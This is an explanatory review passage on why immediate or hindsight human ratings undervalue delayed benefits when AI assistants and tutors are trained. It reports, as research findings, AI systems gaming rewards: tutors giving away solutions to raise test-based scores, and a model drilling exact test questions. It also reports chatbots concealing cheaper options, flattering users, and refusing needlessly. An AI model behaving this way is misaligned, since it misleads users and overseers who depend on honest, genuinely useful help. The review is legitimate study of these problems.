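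The advice to rest wins 99% of these comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it about 4.6 points higher. A rater who judged immediately but knew the odds could always prefer the advice to see a doctor. Hindsight ratings can thus undervalue caution more than immediate ones do. Scores from 1 to 5 wouldn't help much, since a disaster can lower a score by at most four points. It would be better to show each rater what happened to all 100 people and ask which response they would want the assistant to give.

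Developers could also measure how strongly outcomes influence their raters. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a procedure in which people rate ten decisions, then rate the same decisions a week later with different outcomes. Larger changes in their ratings indicate more outcome bias, although some of the change will be ordinary inconsistency.

*MONA* (2025) argues for deliberately relying on foresight. It proposes training an AI on an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects, rather than on what later happens. An AI rewarded for outcomes may achieve them in ways its overseers don't understand or want. For example, an AI tutor rewarded for Friday's test score might drill the student on the exact questions, but a teacher rating each response would probably object. However, the method depends on how well the overseer predicts,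 and a teacher who overlooks the value of hints would pass that mistake on to the AI.

### Defending a decision and missing the harm

People who acted on a response may also want to defend it. Someone who left their partner on an AI's advice has a reason to keep believing the advice was good, since otherwise the break-up may have been a mistake. The shoppers in Liang's study readily lowered their ratings when a product turned out to be unsuitable, but they had spent no money and could return it. A hired annotator who reads about the break-up has no decision to defend, but knows less about the relationship.

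Other users never discover that anything went wrong. The Claude users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, for example, still gave an above-average share of thumbs up. The Turkish students who had practised with GPT Base reported no loss even after sitting the exam, and they could not see how they would have done with a textbook.

Liang and colleagues found a similar gap in their own method. In one simulated conversation, a customer who couldn't see the prices wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight judgments mentioned only the $950 one and presented it as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and would have been satisfied to find that it had the right racks. The purchase had a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1, but the customer couldn't tell from the hindsight that there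 was a cheaper one.

The human study had the same problem with people who bought nothing. If a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that no television met their needs, the customer would have learned nothing that could lower their second rating. Ratings given in hindsight therefore penalise bad recommendations but not advice against good options. An unnecessary refusal can also go unpenalised if the user gives up and never learns what the answer would have made possible.

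Simulation can reduce this problem by telling raters things that the user would never find out. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the simulated customer gets complete information about outcomes, and this would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher. In the shop, that information comes from a complete list of products and prices. For a struggling student or a troubled relationship, the simulator would have to predict what would have happened after the other response, and a confident guess could mislead the raters as badly as the assistant had misled the user.

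## Judging whole conversations and measuring outcomes

A hindsight rating reflects only what the rater notices. Developers can instead let a conversation continue and score how it ends, or test users afterwards without asking for their opinion. Measuring over a longer period captures more of a response's delayed benefit, but it takes more resources and makes it harder to tell which response produced that benefit.

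### A few more messages

Clarifying questions were a convenient early test because their benefit arrives as soon as the user replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that annotators prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a clarifying question. Someone who asks about "football", for example, could mean more than one sport. In their method, each annotator replies to the clarifying question and sees the model's final answer before choosing between the responses. The response that most annotators prefer wins, and a direct answer wins any tie so the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

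Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators, using factual questions that real people had already answered, sometimes differently. The table shows how well three small models' final answers matched the answers people wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
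| Always asks, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on choices made after the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging clarifying questions after the final answer improved all three models by 5 to 7 points, while the single-turn reward model clearly improved only one. This suggests that single-turn preferences are a poor way to identify useful questions. However, the reward model ranked clarifying questions only against one another, so the result doesn't test whether single-turn preferences favour direct answers over questions.

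The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because they knew the answer they were looking for. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. This may partly explain why asking clarifying questions helped even when the original question was unambiguous.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer tasks. To score a response, they had a language model play the user and continue the chat for about two more turns. They did this three times and averaged the results:

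score of a response = average over the continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

Task success is measured by comparing the end result with a reference, such as the known solution to a maths problem. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these scores and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance. The share of correct maths answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of working code rose from 11% to 13%, and a measure of how closely a document matched its target rose from 35.0 to 36.8. Interactivity rose by 46%, but training had rewarded engagement directly.

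The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10% before training, and on 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

In a study with 201 people who wrote a document with an AI's help, Wu and colleagues found that their trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people took by 10.4%, compared with the original model. Participants rated the conversation every three turns, and later in the conversation their ratings of the original model fell while those of the trained model rose. A rater who stopped early would therefore have missed part of the difference. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the participants rated their own documents, and the study didn't test whether they had become better writers.

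Looking a few turns ahead would not necessarily favour the hint in the jacket question. Suppose the conversation reaches $80 after 60 tokens (pieces of words) with the direct answer and after 200 tokens with the hint. Both conversations get full marks for task success. At the length penalty Wu and colleagues used for maths, the answer loses 0.03 points and the hint loses 0.10, so the hint scores higher only if the judge rates it more than 0.07 points higher for engagement. A longer simulation would not change this, because the task-success score depends on whether the conversation contains the right answer, not on whether the student could find it alone.

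### Tutors trained on a simulated student's test

A tutor's reward can instead depend on how well a simulated student does in a test, but this too can reward giving away the answer. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the simulated student tries to solve the same problem after the conversation, with the tutor's words still in view. Macina, Kapur and Sachan point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) that the easiest way for a tutor to raise the student's score on such a test is to state the solution, so training needs a separate penalty for doing so.

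Macina and colleagues changed the test in two ways. The student has to solve a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and can see only its own side of the conversation, because the software replaces everything the tutor said with a placeholder. The student is a small language model that makes real mistakes rather than acting confused. It attempts the new problem 16 times without tutoring and 16 times after it, and the tutor's reward depends on how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

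learning gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

If the student's success rate rises from 40% to 70%, the gain is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

A tutor trained on this test alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student gained as much as one taught by a tutor trained not to. Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. Macina and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

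After training, the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often. But training also removed the tutor's useful habit of gradually reducing help and setting independent work. Each simulation covers a conversation about one problem, and the benefit of reducing help comes later. So the method, which was meant to account for later benefits, still undervalues any that come after the simulation ends.

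The simulated student also doesn't learn the way a person does. Training never changes it, and its only memory of a lesson is the text it wrote, so it can't forget a method a few days later as a person might. Macina and colleagues tested their tutors on teaching benchmarks and with another simulated student, so we still don't know how much the tutors would teach a person.

Other recent projects differ mainly in what they take from the simulation. Instead of using the student's test result, *PEARL* (2026) has a language model judge the whole tutoring conversation on several qualities, so the measure is still an opinion. *MIMESIS* (2026) also has the simulator generate the user's thoughts and reactions, and turns them into feedback on individual responses. This could help identify which message in a long conversation affected the outcome, if real users would have reacted the same way.

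### Whether simulated users behave like people

The choice of simulated student can affect what a tutor learns. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors with a reward based on the move a simulated student chose after reading the tutor's advice. The tutor trained with a simulator that had been trained to imitate students was better than the one trained with GPT-5.4 prompted to play the student. *The Assistance Dilemma* cites research finding that models told to act confused make artificial mistakes and learn unnaturally well. A tutor trained on such a student would learn that almost any hint works.

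The most detailed comparison with people covers customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how 451 people and 31 simulated users dealt with the same AI agent. The people carried out 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little frustration, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

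The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall rating of the agent by 18% of the scale. On a combined measure of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while groups of real people scored about 93 when compared with one another. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

The gap varied by measure. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people in how they reacted to errors, scoring about 88 against 93.5, but no simulator came close in communication style. Zhou and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and customer-service tasks offer little to learn, so their results are evidence about whether simulated users take offence as people do, but not about whether they tire or learn like people.

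Simulated users can make an AI look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Using a different model to simulate the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

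By contrast, *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can replace people effectively and cheaply when evaluating assistants. Both views could be right, because a simulator can be good enough to rank finished assistants and still be a poor basis for training. Training rewards an assistant for whatever the simulator responds to, including the simulator's mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) similarly warns that simulators can learn to exploit the errors of the AI judges that score their realism.

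An overly patient simulated user would probably make an assistant's use of these behaviours look better than it is. Many students in Tennessee did not think about the hints they got, so a simulated student who always does would make hints look too useful. A simulated user who never takes offence would make tactless criticism look harmless, and one who calmly accepts every refusal would hide how annoying a needless one is. Training with such users could therefore replace a bias against these behaviours with a bias in their favour.

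### A whole session, with a test before and after

Studying real learners avoids the problems of simulation, but it is slow and expensive. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study of AI tutors, with 2,383 participants in the summer of 2026. Participants took a practice quantitative or verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then had an hour with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, or watched unrelated videos. Finally, they took a second test with different questions and no help.

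Scores rose by 7.8 percentage points in the video group, by 14.9 points with human tutors, and by 12.1 to 16.0 points with the 12 AI tutors used in both sections of the exam. After adjustment for starting scores, AI tutoring added about 6 points to what students gained without it, or roughly two more correct answers out of 27. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent, which they define as within 4.1 points of each other. That margin is wide given that human tutoring added only 7 points, although they estimated the actual difference at 0.6 points. No group spent the hour practising alone, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from conversation with the tutor and how much from extra practice.

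### Did experts prefer the tutors that taught more?

StudentBench also collected preferences. In 2,028 reviews, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared two AI-written lesson plans for the same student without knowing which models had written them. They chose between the plans on eight criteria, such as whether the practice problems suited the student's mistakes. They judged plans for an hour of teaching rather than replies to a student, and the students never saw some of the plans.

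The paper doesn't report whether the tutors whose plans experts preferred also produced larger gains. Its appendices relate gains to cost, reply speed and the number of messages students sent, and relate experts' preferences to how often students disputed an answer. Students disputed answers less often with tutors whose practice problems experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the experts noticed something that mattered to students.

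The gains were probably too similar to settle the question anyway. A statistical test detected no difference among the 12 tutors' gains (p = 0.755). Experts liked the plans of Anthropic's Opus models. One version of Opus 4.8 had the highest average gain, at 16.0 points, while Opus 5 came tenth, with 12.6. Each of these averages has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so repeating the study could easily change the order.

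Visible teaching style was no better guide to how much students learned. Software searched the conversations for signs of good teaching, such as repeated questions that checked the student's reasoning. It found such checks in 69% of sessions with Opus 5 and 7% with GPT-5.5 Pro. Students who used GPT-5.5 Pro gained 15.7 points. The software relied on simple wording rules that nobody had validated as predictors of learning, and the difference in gains could be due to chance. Still, the comparison does not suggest that an evaluator can identify the better tutor by counting its questions.

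Northcutt and colleagues also compared short instructions with detailed ones that told tutors, among other things, to have students attempt a problem before getting hints. In an early pilot, average gains were 8.9 points with the detailed instructions and 14.3 with the short ones. With two later models, average gains were 3.5 and 4.6 points higher with the detailed instructions. None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment, and the groups also differed in other ways.

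Before the final test, students rated how helpful their AI tutor had been from 1 to 5, and all 2,139 AI sessions have a rating. The paper doesn't compare these ratings with gains, although that comparison would be closer to preference training. Northcutt and colleagues have released the study's data, so researchers could check whether the students who rated their tutor higher had learned more, and whether the tutors with better ratings taught more.

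The study also shows roughly what it costs to measure outcomes. Each AI tutor taught in about 160 sessions, and participants were each offered $50, so payments came to roughly $8,000 per tutor. With that many sessions, the margin of error on the difference between two tutors is about 3.3 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 11 times as many sessions, or $88,000 per tutor, before the cost of writing tests and running the AI. Scoring individual responses this way would be impractical, because one hint has a much smaller effect than an hour of tutoring.

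Tests like these are better suited to choosing between general policies, such as whether a tutor gives a hint or a worked solution first. Developers could then instruct raters to favour the policy that produced better results. But these students took their second test straight after tutoring, so a policy chosen this way could still be wrong for an exam a month later.

### Weeks and months

Some effects appear only with repeated use. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Neither a test after one session nor a rating of one response could detect such a change.

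*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to study effects like this. One is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to different versions of a chatbot and survey them at intervals. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran one for four weeks, measuring how lonely participants felt and how much they socialised with other people. Later in 2025, Guingrich and Graziano followed users of a companion chatbot for three weeks, and Kirk and colleagues spent four weeks testing whether models that seek a relationship with the user make people dependent on them.

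Random assignment lets such trials show what a chatbot caused. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the AI that people rated most helpful left them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. But participants in these trials have to keep appointments for weeks, and many drop out. Those who remain know that researchers are reading their conversations, which may change what they say. A few weeks is also short compared with a school year or a friendship.

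Researchers can study real use over longer periods by analysing records of ordinary conversations, but AI companies own most of this data, and users' lives change for many reasons besides the chatbot. Someone who talks to an AI more as they become lonelier may be using it because they are lonely. Simulation avoids both problems, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated lives become less realistic the longer they run.

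One proposal is to build long-term measurement into model development. Researchers would collect conversations that span months, along with established measures of well-being, skill and dependence, and use the results in training. They would also record when things were said, because ten mentions of dark thoughts in one conversation may just be curiosity, whereas one mention a week for ten weeks may be a sign of a serious problem.

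Questionnaires are too slow to guide training directly, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that models could estimate some of these measures from what users write. They accept that these estimates are only weak approximations unless carefully validated. Using them as a reward is also risky, because an assistant could raise its score by getting users to write more cheerfully, or by steering them away from their problems, without improving their lives. A developer would need to keep asking some users directly to check whether the estimates were still accurate.

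Even a perfect measure of well-being would not show which responses had helped, because a user may receive thousands of them over three months. A trial can assign people to a more candid or a less candid assistant and compare the groups, but it can't show whether a particular piece of criticism was worth the disappointment it caused. The models may also be out of date by the time a long trial is finished, which Northcutt and colleagues give as a reason for testing students immediately.

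### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate job training or schooling, and one of their solutions is the surrogate index, developed by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. It combines several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome. Suppose a developer wants to know how hints affect an exam at the end of the year. Older school records show how students with different quiz results and study habits did in that exam. The developer randomly gives new students either hints or answers, records the same early measurements for a few weeks, and calculates

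index for a student = average exam score of past students with the same early measurements

estimated effect of hints = average index with hints − average index with answers

The developer then has an estimate within weeks instead of a year. Immediate ratings could be one of the early measurements, which would test their usefulness. If students' ratings added nothing to the prediction once their quiz results were known, the ratings would get no weight in the index.

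The method depends on the strong assumption that hints affect exam results only through the early measurements. If copying answers also made students give up sooner on hard problems, and no early measurement captured this, the index would understate the harm. The relationship in the older records must also hold for students who use AI.

The Turkish trial shows how badly this can go wrong. In ordinary classes, students who do better in practice probably also do better in exams. Suppose each extra point in practice goes with half a point more in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, so an index based only on practice would predict an exam gain of about 7 points, but students scored about 5 points lower. When a chatbot supplies the answers, practice scores no longer predict exam scores in the same way.

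A short quiz taken without AI would be a much better early measurement, but a tutor rewarded for quiz scores might teach to the quiz, which would raise the index without improving exam results. Developers would therefore have to follow some students through to the exam and check, after each round of training, whether the index still predicts their results.

### Why return visits are a poor substitute

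Companies can already measure whether nearly every user comes back over the long term. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, show why this is a poor substitute for measuring benefit. Denton and colleagues recount that these systems first optimised for clicks, views and likes. When researchers and platforms realised that these often conflicted with users' longer-term interests, they turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people stayed and kept using the platform. Optimising for that often failed to reduce harms such as addictive use, and sometimes made them worse.

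The change lengthened the measurement period but did not bring the measure any closer to users' welfare. People return to a service for many reasons, including habit and the lack of an alternative. Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being instead, but Denton and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

An AI assistant trained to bring people back could learn some of the same behaviour that immediate ratings reward. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirming advice made people more eager to use the AI again but less willing to repair their relationships. Return visits could be even more misleading for teaching, because a student who has learned to work backwards from a discount has one less reason to come back, while a student who copied the $80 will need help again with the next percentage problem. To tell these students apart, a developer could occasionally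 ask returning students to try a problem without help and record whether they can solve it.

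## Rubrics, written principles and the user's own goals

Measuring outcomes takes time that developers rarely have between versions of a model. A cheaper option is to keep the raters but change the question. A rubric replaces "which response is better?" with several narrower questions, such as whether a response is accurate and whether it leaves the learner some of the work. The developer then decides how much each answer counts:

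score = (weight 1 × rating for accuracy) + (weight 2 × rating for leaving work to the learner) + …

In an ordinary comparison, raters choose these weights, and many may give the second no weight at all. With a rubric, a rater who prefers the direct answer to the jacket question can still record that the hint leaves the student a step to do. The developer can then reward the hint, but how useful that reward is depends on how accurately the developer has guessed what helps people later.

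Raters also have to judge each quality separately. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed people with teaching experience 210 pairs of maths conversations, one with a human tutor and one with an AI tutor. For each pair, five raters chose the better tutor for engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness. Raters preferred the AI tutor on all four, although its lead in engagement wasn't significant. They often disagreed with one another, and the tutor they preferred on one quality tended to win on the others too. Good tutors may be good at several things, or raters may have formed one overall impression and applied it to all four qualities.

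The raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation. The AI tutor's conversations were longer in 135 pairs and shorter in 68, yet raters generally judged the tutor more concise. Conciseness here partly meant making steady progress, so a long conversation could still deserve a good score. But asking raters a narrower question doesn't help them judge turns they haven't seen.

### Google's teaching rubric

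Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's Gemini models for teaching, has built its evaluations around a rubric. For *LearnLM* (2024), the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a goal and personality for the learner and instructions for the tutor. Experienced tutors played the learner and talked to two AI models in turn. Other experts read the transcripts, rated each model on 29 questions and said which had taught better.

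The reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three rival models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had built it from. The experts who had played the learners preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team repeated the design with newer models in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). 189 educators played learners, and 206 experts reviewed the conversations. The rubric had 25 items under five principles, and reviewers rated their agreement with each item on a seven-point scale.

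| Principle | Example of what reviewers rated |
|---|---|
| Manages cognitive load | Whether responses were a suitable length |
| Inspires active learning | Whether the tutor gave away answers too quickly |
| Deepens metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) | Whether the tutor guided students to find their own mistakes |
| Stimulates curiosity | Whether the tutor responded well to frustration |
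| Adapts to the learner | Whether the tutor withheld information unproductively |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on all five principles. Reviewers thought it taught better than ChatGPT-4o in 61% of match-ups, excluding ties, and ranked it first for helping learners reach their goals. But the educators who had played those learners ranked the two models equally on this. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was no good as a tutor.

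The LearnLM team attributes this gap to a difference between what students immediately find helpful and what is good teaching. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested what the learners had learned, and most of them were experts pretending not to know the material. Reviewers also filled in the rubric before stating their preference, which may have led them to favour the qualities it lists.

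According to two items in the table, a tutor should not give away answers too quickly but should not withhold information unproductively either. A reviewer therefore has to decide when withholding stops being productive, which requires the same prediction about the learner as an ordinary comparison does. The team itself is unsure how well high rubric scores translate into learning.

### Whether the items predict learning

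Few studies of AI tutors have checked whether people learn from them. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational AI tutors. Of these, 76 assessed the quality of the teaching or something closer to its effects. Only 10 measured what people learned, and only one met the review's standard for showing that learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies had different aims, such as building a better simulated student, so the low count isn't evidence that the tutors failed to teach.

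Khan Academy's experiments on its tutor, Khanmigo, come close to a direct test. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation randomly assigns conversations to different versions of Khanmigo. An AI judge checks whether Khanmigo gave away the final answer before the student submitted one, much like the item in Google's rubric. The main measure of success is whether students who used Khanmigo then get another question in the same exercise right without its help. If withholding the answer helps students learn, the two measures should tend to improve together.

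The table shows the changes Udeshi and colleagues list as significant, with margins of error for the success measure. A dash means they list no significant change.

| Change to Khanmigo | Gave away the answer | Later question right |
|---|---|---|
| Less guidance from the component that checks the maths | −85.5% | – |
| Tutor learns how well the student has mastered the skill | −55.2% | – |
| Newer model writes the tutor's responses | −96.7% | – |
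| Tutor learns the student's mastery of earlier skills, suggests review and gives a worked example | – | +2.7% (± 2.5) |
| Tutor learns which questions the student got right and wrong | – | +3.4% (± 3.8) |
| Newer model checks the maths | – | +3.4% (± 3.4) |

Giving away far fewer answers had no detectable effect on how students did on the later question. One of the changes that seemed to help involved showing students more, by giving them a worked example. However, the gains are barely distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error for the fifth row includes zero.

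Withholding answers may still help students despite these results. If Khanmigo seldom gave answers away to begin with, an 85% cut would affect few conversations and could hardly change the average. The benefit might also come later than the next few minutes. The Turkish trial did find an exam benefit, but only compared with a chatbot that usually gave the solution. Still, a developer who gave this rubric item a large weight would be relying more on theory than on Khan Academy's results.

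The first change in the table also reduced students' cognitive engagement by 18%, as measured by another AI judge. Udeshi and colleagues think students kept asking for the answer when they no longer got it.

Raters can agree closely on an item that predicts very little. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two people independently rated how much help each of 300 responses gave, and they agreed on 95% of them. Yet the average level of help added almost nothing to predictions of exam scores, perhaps because so few responses were hints.

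A transcript of the tutor's words also doesn't show what the student did with them. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI tutor used in different semesters of a programming course at Berkeley. Both scored about 88% or higher on all eight rubric items, so the rubric hardly distinguished them. The next versions of students' code showed a larger difference. In all five assignments, the share of feedback that students acted on was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with the newer tutor. On the first assignment, they applied that feedback correctly 56% of the time with the newer tutor and 26% with the older one, but on the fourth the newer tutor's figure was lower, at 56% compared with 60%.

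Students' ratings of helpfulness were more closely related to whether they used the feedback than to the rubric scores. This is partly because the survey's two highest options were for helpful feedback that had fixed everything and helpful feedback that had not. Niousha and colleagues did not measure learning, and the students in the two semesters may have differed.

Developers could choose rubric items by randomly varying a tutor's behaviour, testing students later, and keeping the items that predicted the results. They would have to repeat this after each round of training, as with the surrogate index. Checking the rubric against raters' choices, as the MOOVE study did with clinicians, is not enough, because a rater who misses a danger will miss it in both the rubric and the choices.

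### Training on written principles

A written principle can reward a behaviour even if raters dislike it. In the training data for *LearnLM*, each conversation starts with an instruction, such as not to reveal the answer, and raters judge how well the responses follow it. The LearnLM team then uses these judgments for RLHF. A rater who finds hints irritating should still give a hint a high score when the instruction calls for one, and a low score when it calls for a direct answer.

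The team chose this method after consulting schools and education companies. They concluded that no single definition of good teaching would suit every age, subject and culture, so teachers and developers should specify what they want. The method moves the decision about delayed benefit from the rater to whoever writes the instruction.

AI companies also write general principles for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers all three behaviours. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, and not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also treats needless refusals as having drawbacks rather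 than as automatically safe.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revises regularly. OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic and to act as a firm sounding board when users ask for criticism. If a conversation seems to be moving away from a user's broader goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

These documents describe what the companies want, but their models may behave differently. OpenAI had already included the instruction against sycophancy in its Model Spec in February 2025, two months before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Khan Academy's rule is that Khanmigo should never give away a final answer, but staff easily collected 63 cases in which it had. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 then cut the rate of such cases by 97% without any new instructions, so compliance with the rule depended heavily on the model. Students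 also quickly find new ways to coax answers out of Khanmigo, which undoes part of each improvement.

A different problem, raised by Denton and colleagues, is that training on written principles still usually means judging isolated responses. A principle against unhealthy reliance is hard to apply this way, because one direct answer doesn't make anyone dependent, and the hundredth answer may look exactly like the first.

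### Who decides what is good for a user

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training AI on immediate preferences without enough attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that the benefits of AI, such as a finished task or a feeling of relief, are easy to see in ratings, while many of its harms build up with repeated use. A worker may slowly lose a skill, or someone used to constant affirmation may become less patient with friends. Other harms, such as weaker norms of give and take, appear only when many people change their habits.

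Experiments support some of these effects on individuals, but several of the warnings about society are speculative. Denton and colleagues also accept that training on preferences is not the only cause. They call on developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values, and they don't want to replace people's preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

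In their August 2026 position paper, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues want AI companies to provide at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly justify any disagreement, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues consider immediate preference a reasonable target for coding, summarising and similar work.

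One of their examples is a person who keeps asking whether someone's mixed romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a sensible reply on any one evening. Over several weeks, such replies could help the person put off looking honestly at the situation, but someone rating one reply at a time would have no reason to mark any of them down.

One argument for respecting users' autonomy is that they know things about their situation that an evaluator who sees only the message does not. An adult who wants an answer may have a deadline, may never need the skill again, or may already have spent an hour on the problem. Even if the evaluator could predict the consequences perfectly, the user might reasonably care more about a free evening than about learning how percentages work.

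The evaluator's theory of what benefits users may also be wrong. The Turkish results and the research on worked examples both give reason to doubt that hints are always better. A user who makes a poor choice bears the consequences and can choose differently next time, but a developer who trains a mistaken theory into an assistant may leave millions of people to work around it.

These objections are strongest against unrequested hints, where the assistant withholds something that the user wants and could safely have. They are much weaker against honest disagreement, because someone who asks whether their business plan is sound has asked for an assessment, and a frank one respects their choice better than flattery does. A refusal is paternalistic if it withholds information about a risk that only the user would bear, but not if it protects someone else, as when the assistant declines to help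 a user read their partner's messages.

Age and setting matter too. A teacher can reasonably decide that a class of twelve-year-olds should attempt a problem before seeing the answer, and few people would want a software company to make that decision for adults at work.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose their mode, can reverse that choice and are told what each mode is for. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. An opt-in mode also can't help people who never turn it on, and these may include the people most attached to reassurance. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the mode could detect patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, point them out and offer a change of role. There is good reason to ask users first, since some would welcome this and others would find it intrusive.

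### Asking for the goal first

Study modes put part of this idea into practice. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks about the user's aims and level, then guides the user with questions and partial explanations instead of simply giving the answer. The user can turn it off at any time.

This removes much of the conflict with autonomy, because the user has asked for the difficulty. But people's goals aren't always consistent. A student may choose study mode in September and want the answer the night before the homework is due. If the student can turn the mode off at any time, it helps mainly when they are still willing to use it. If only a teacher can turn it off, the student may open another chatbot.

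A study mode can also look better than it is because the people who choose it may be unusually motivated. Khan Academy's main measures of success improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, when teachers no longer require students to use the platform. Udeshi and colleagues believe that the students who remain are more motivated. To find out what a study mode adds, developers would have to offer it to a random selection of users.

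An assistant must also act on what it has been told. Adak and colleagues cite research in which AI tutors responded only weakly to information about a student's errors and skills. To test this, a developer could send the same request with different stated goals and check whether each response suits its goal.

Raters may prefer a finished solution to a question about the user's goals, as they may with any clarifying question. The assistant could reduce this problem by asking once and remembering the answer, or by looking for clues in the conversation before asking.

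### One request from two people

Suppose someone writes, "I joined the customer list to the orders table, and now some customers appear three times. How do I fix it?" They might be a student with a database exam on Friday or an engineer with a report due in half an hour. Response A gives a corrected query and a one-line explanation. Response B asks how many orders the repeated customers have placed and what each row of the joined table represents.

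The table gives invented values for each response, including delayed benefit.

| Who is asking | A: corrected query | B: guiding question |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Engineer | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average, if half the requests come from each | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A rater who sees only the message has no basis for choosing, even if they know how much each response would help each person. The same thing happened in the earlier tie, where half of the students gained nothing from a hint. An assistant that always gives A, or always gives B, averages a value of 0.7. If it knows who is asking, it can give the student B and the engineer A, for an average of 1.0. Raters who see the stated goal can make the same distinction, and a developer can change the weights in a rubric to match.

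The goal alone doesn't determine how much help the assistant should give. On Monday, the guiding question is a good start for the student, who can work out that a customer with three orders now has three rows. If the question doesn't help, the assistant should explain the point and set a similar problem. On Thursday night, with four other topics to revise, the student may do better to read the solution and then try one more problem alone.

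In Google's arena, one educator was impressed when a tutor adapted to a "time crunch", while another complained that a tutor had handed over the homework answers as soon as the educator mentioned being short of time. Reviewers using a rubric item about adapting to the learner's needs would have to decide which of these tutors had done so.

The engineer should get the corrected query first. But if the report adds up customers' account balances, the repeated rows will have caused some balances to be counted three times, and removing those rows from the list won't correct totals the engineer has already copied elsewhere. The assistant should add a sentence about this, because the engineer would want to know about the wrong totals before sending the report, even if they don't want a lesson on joining tables.
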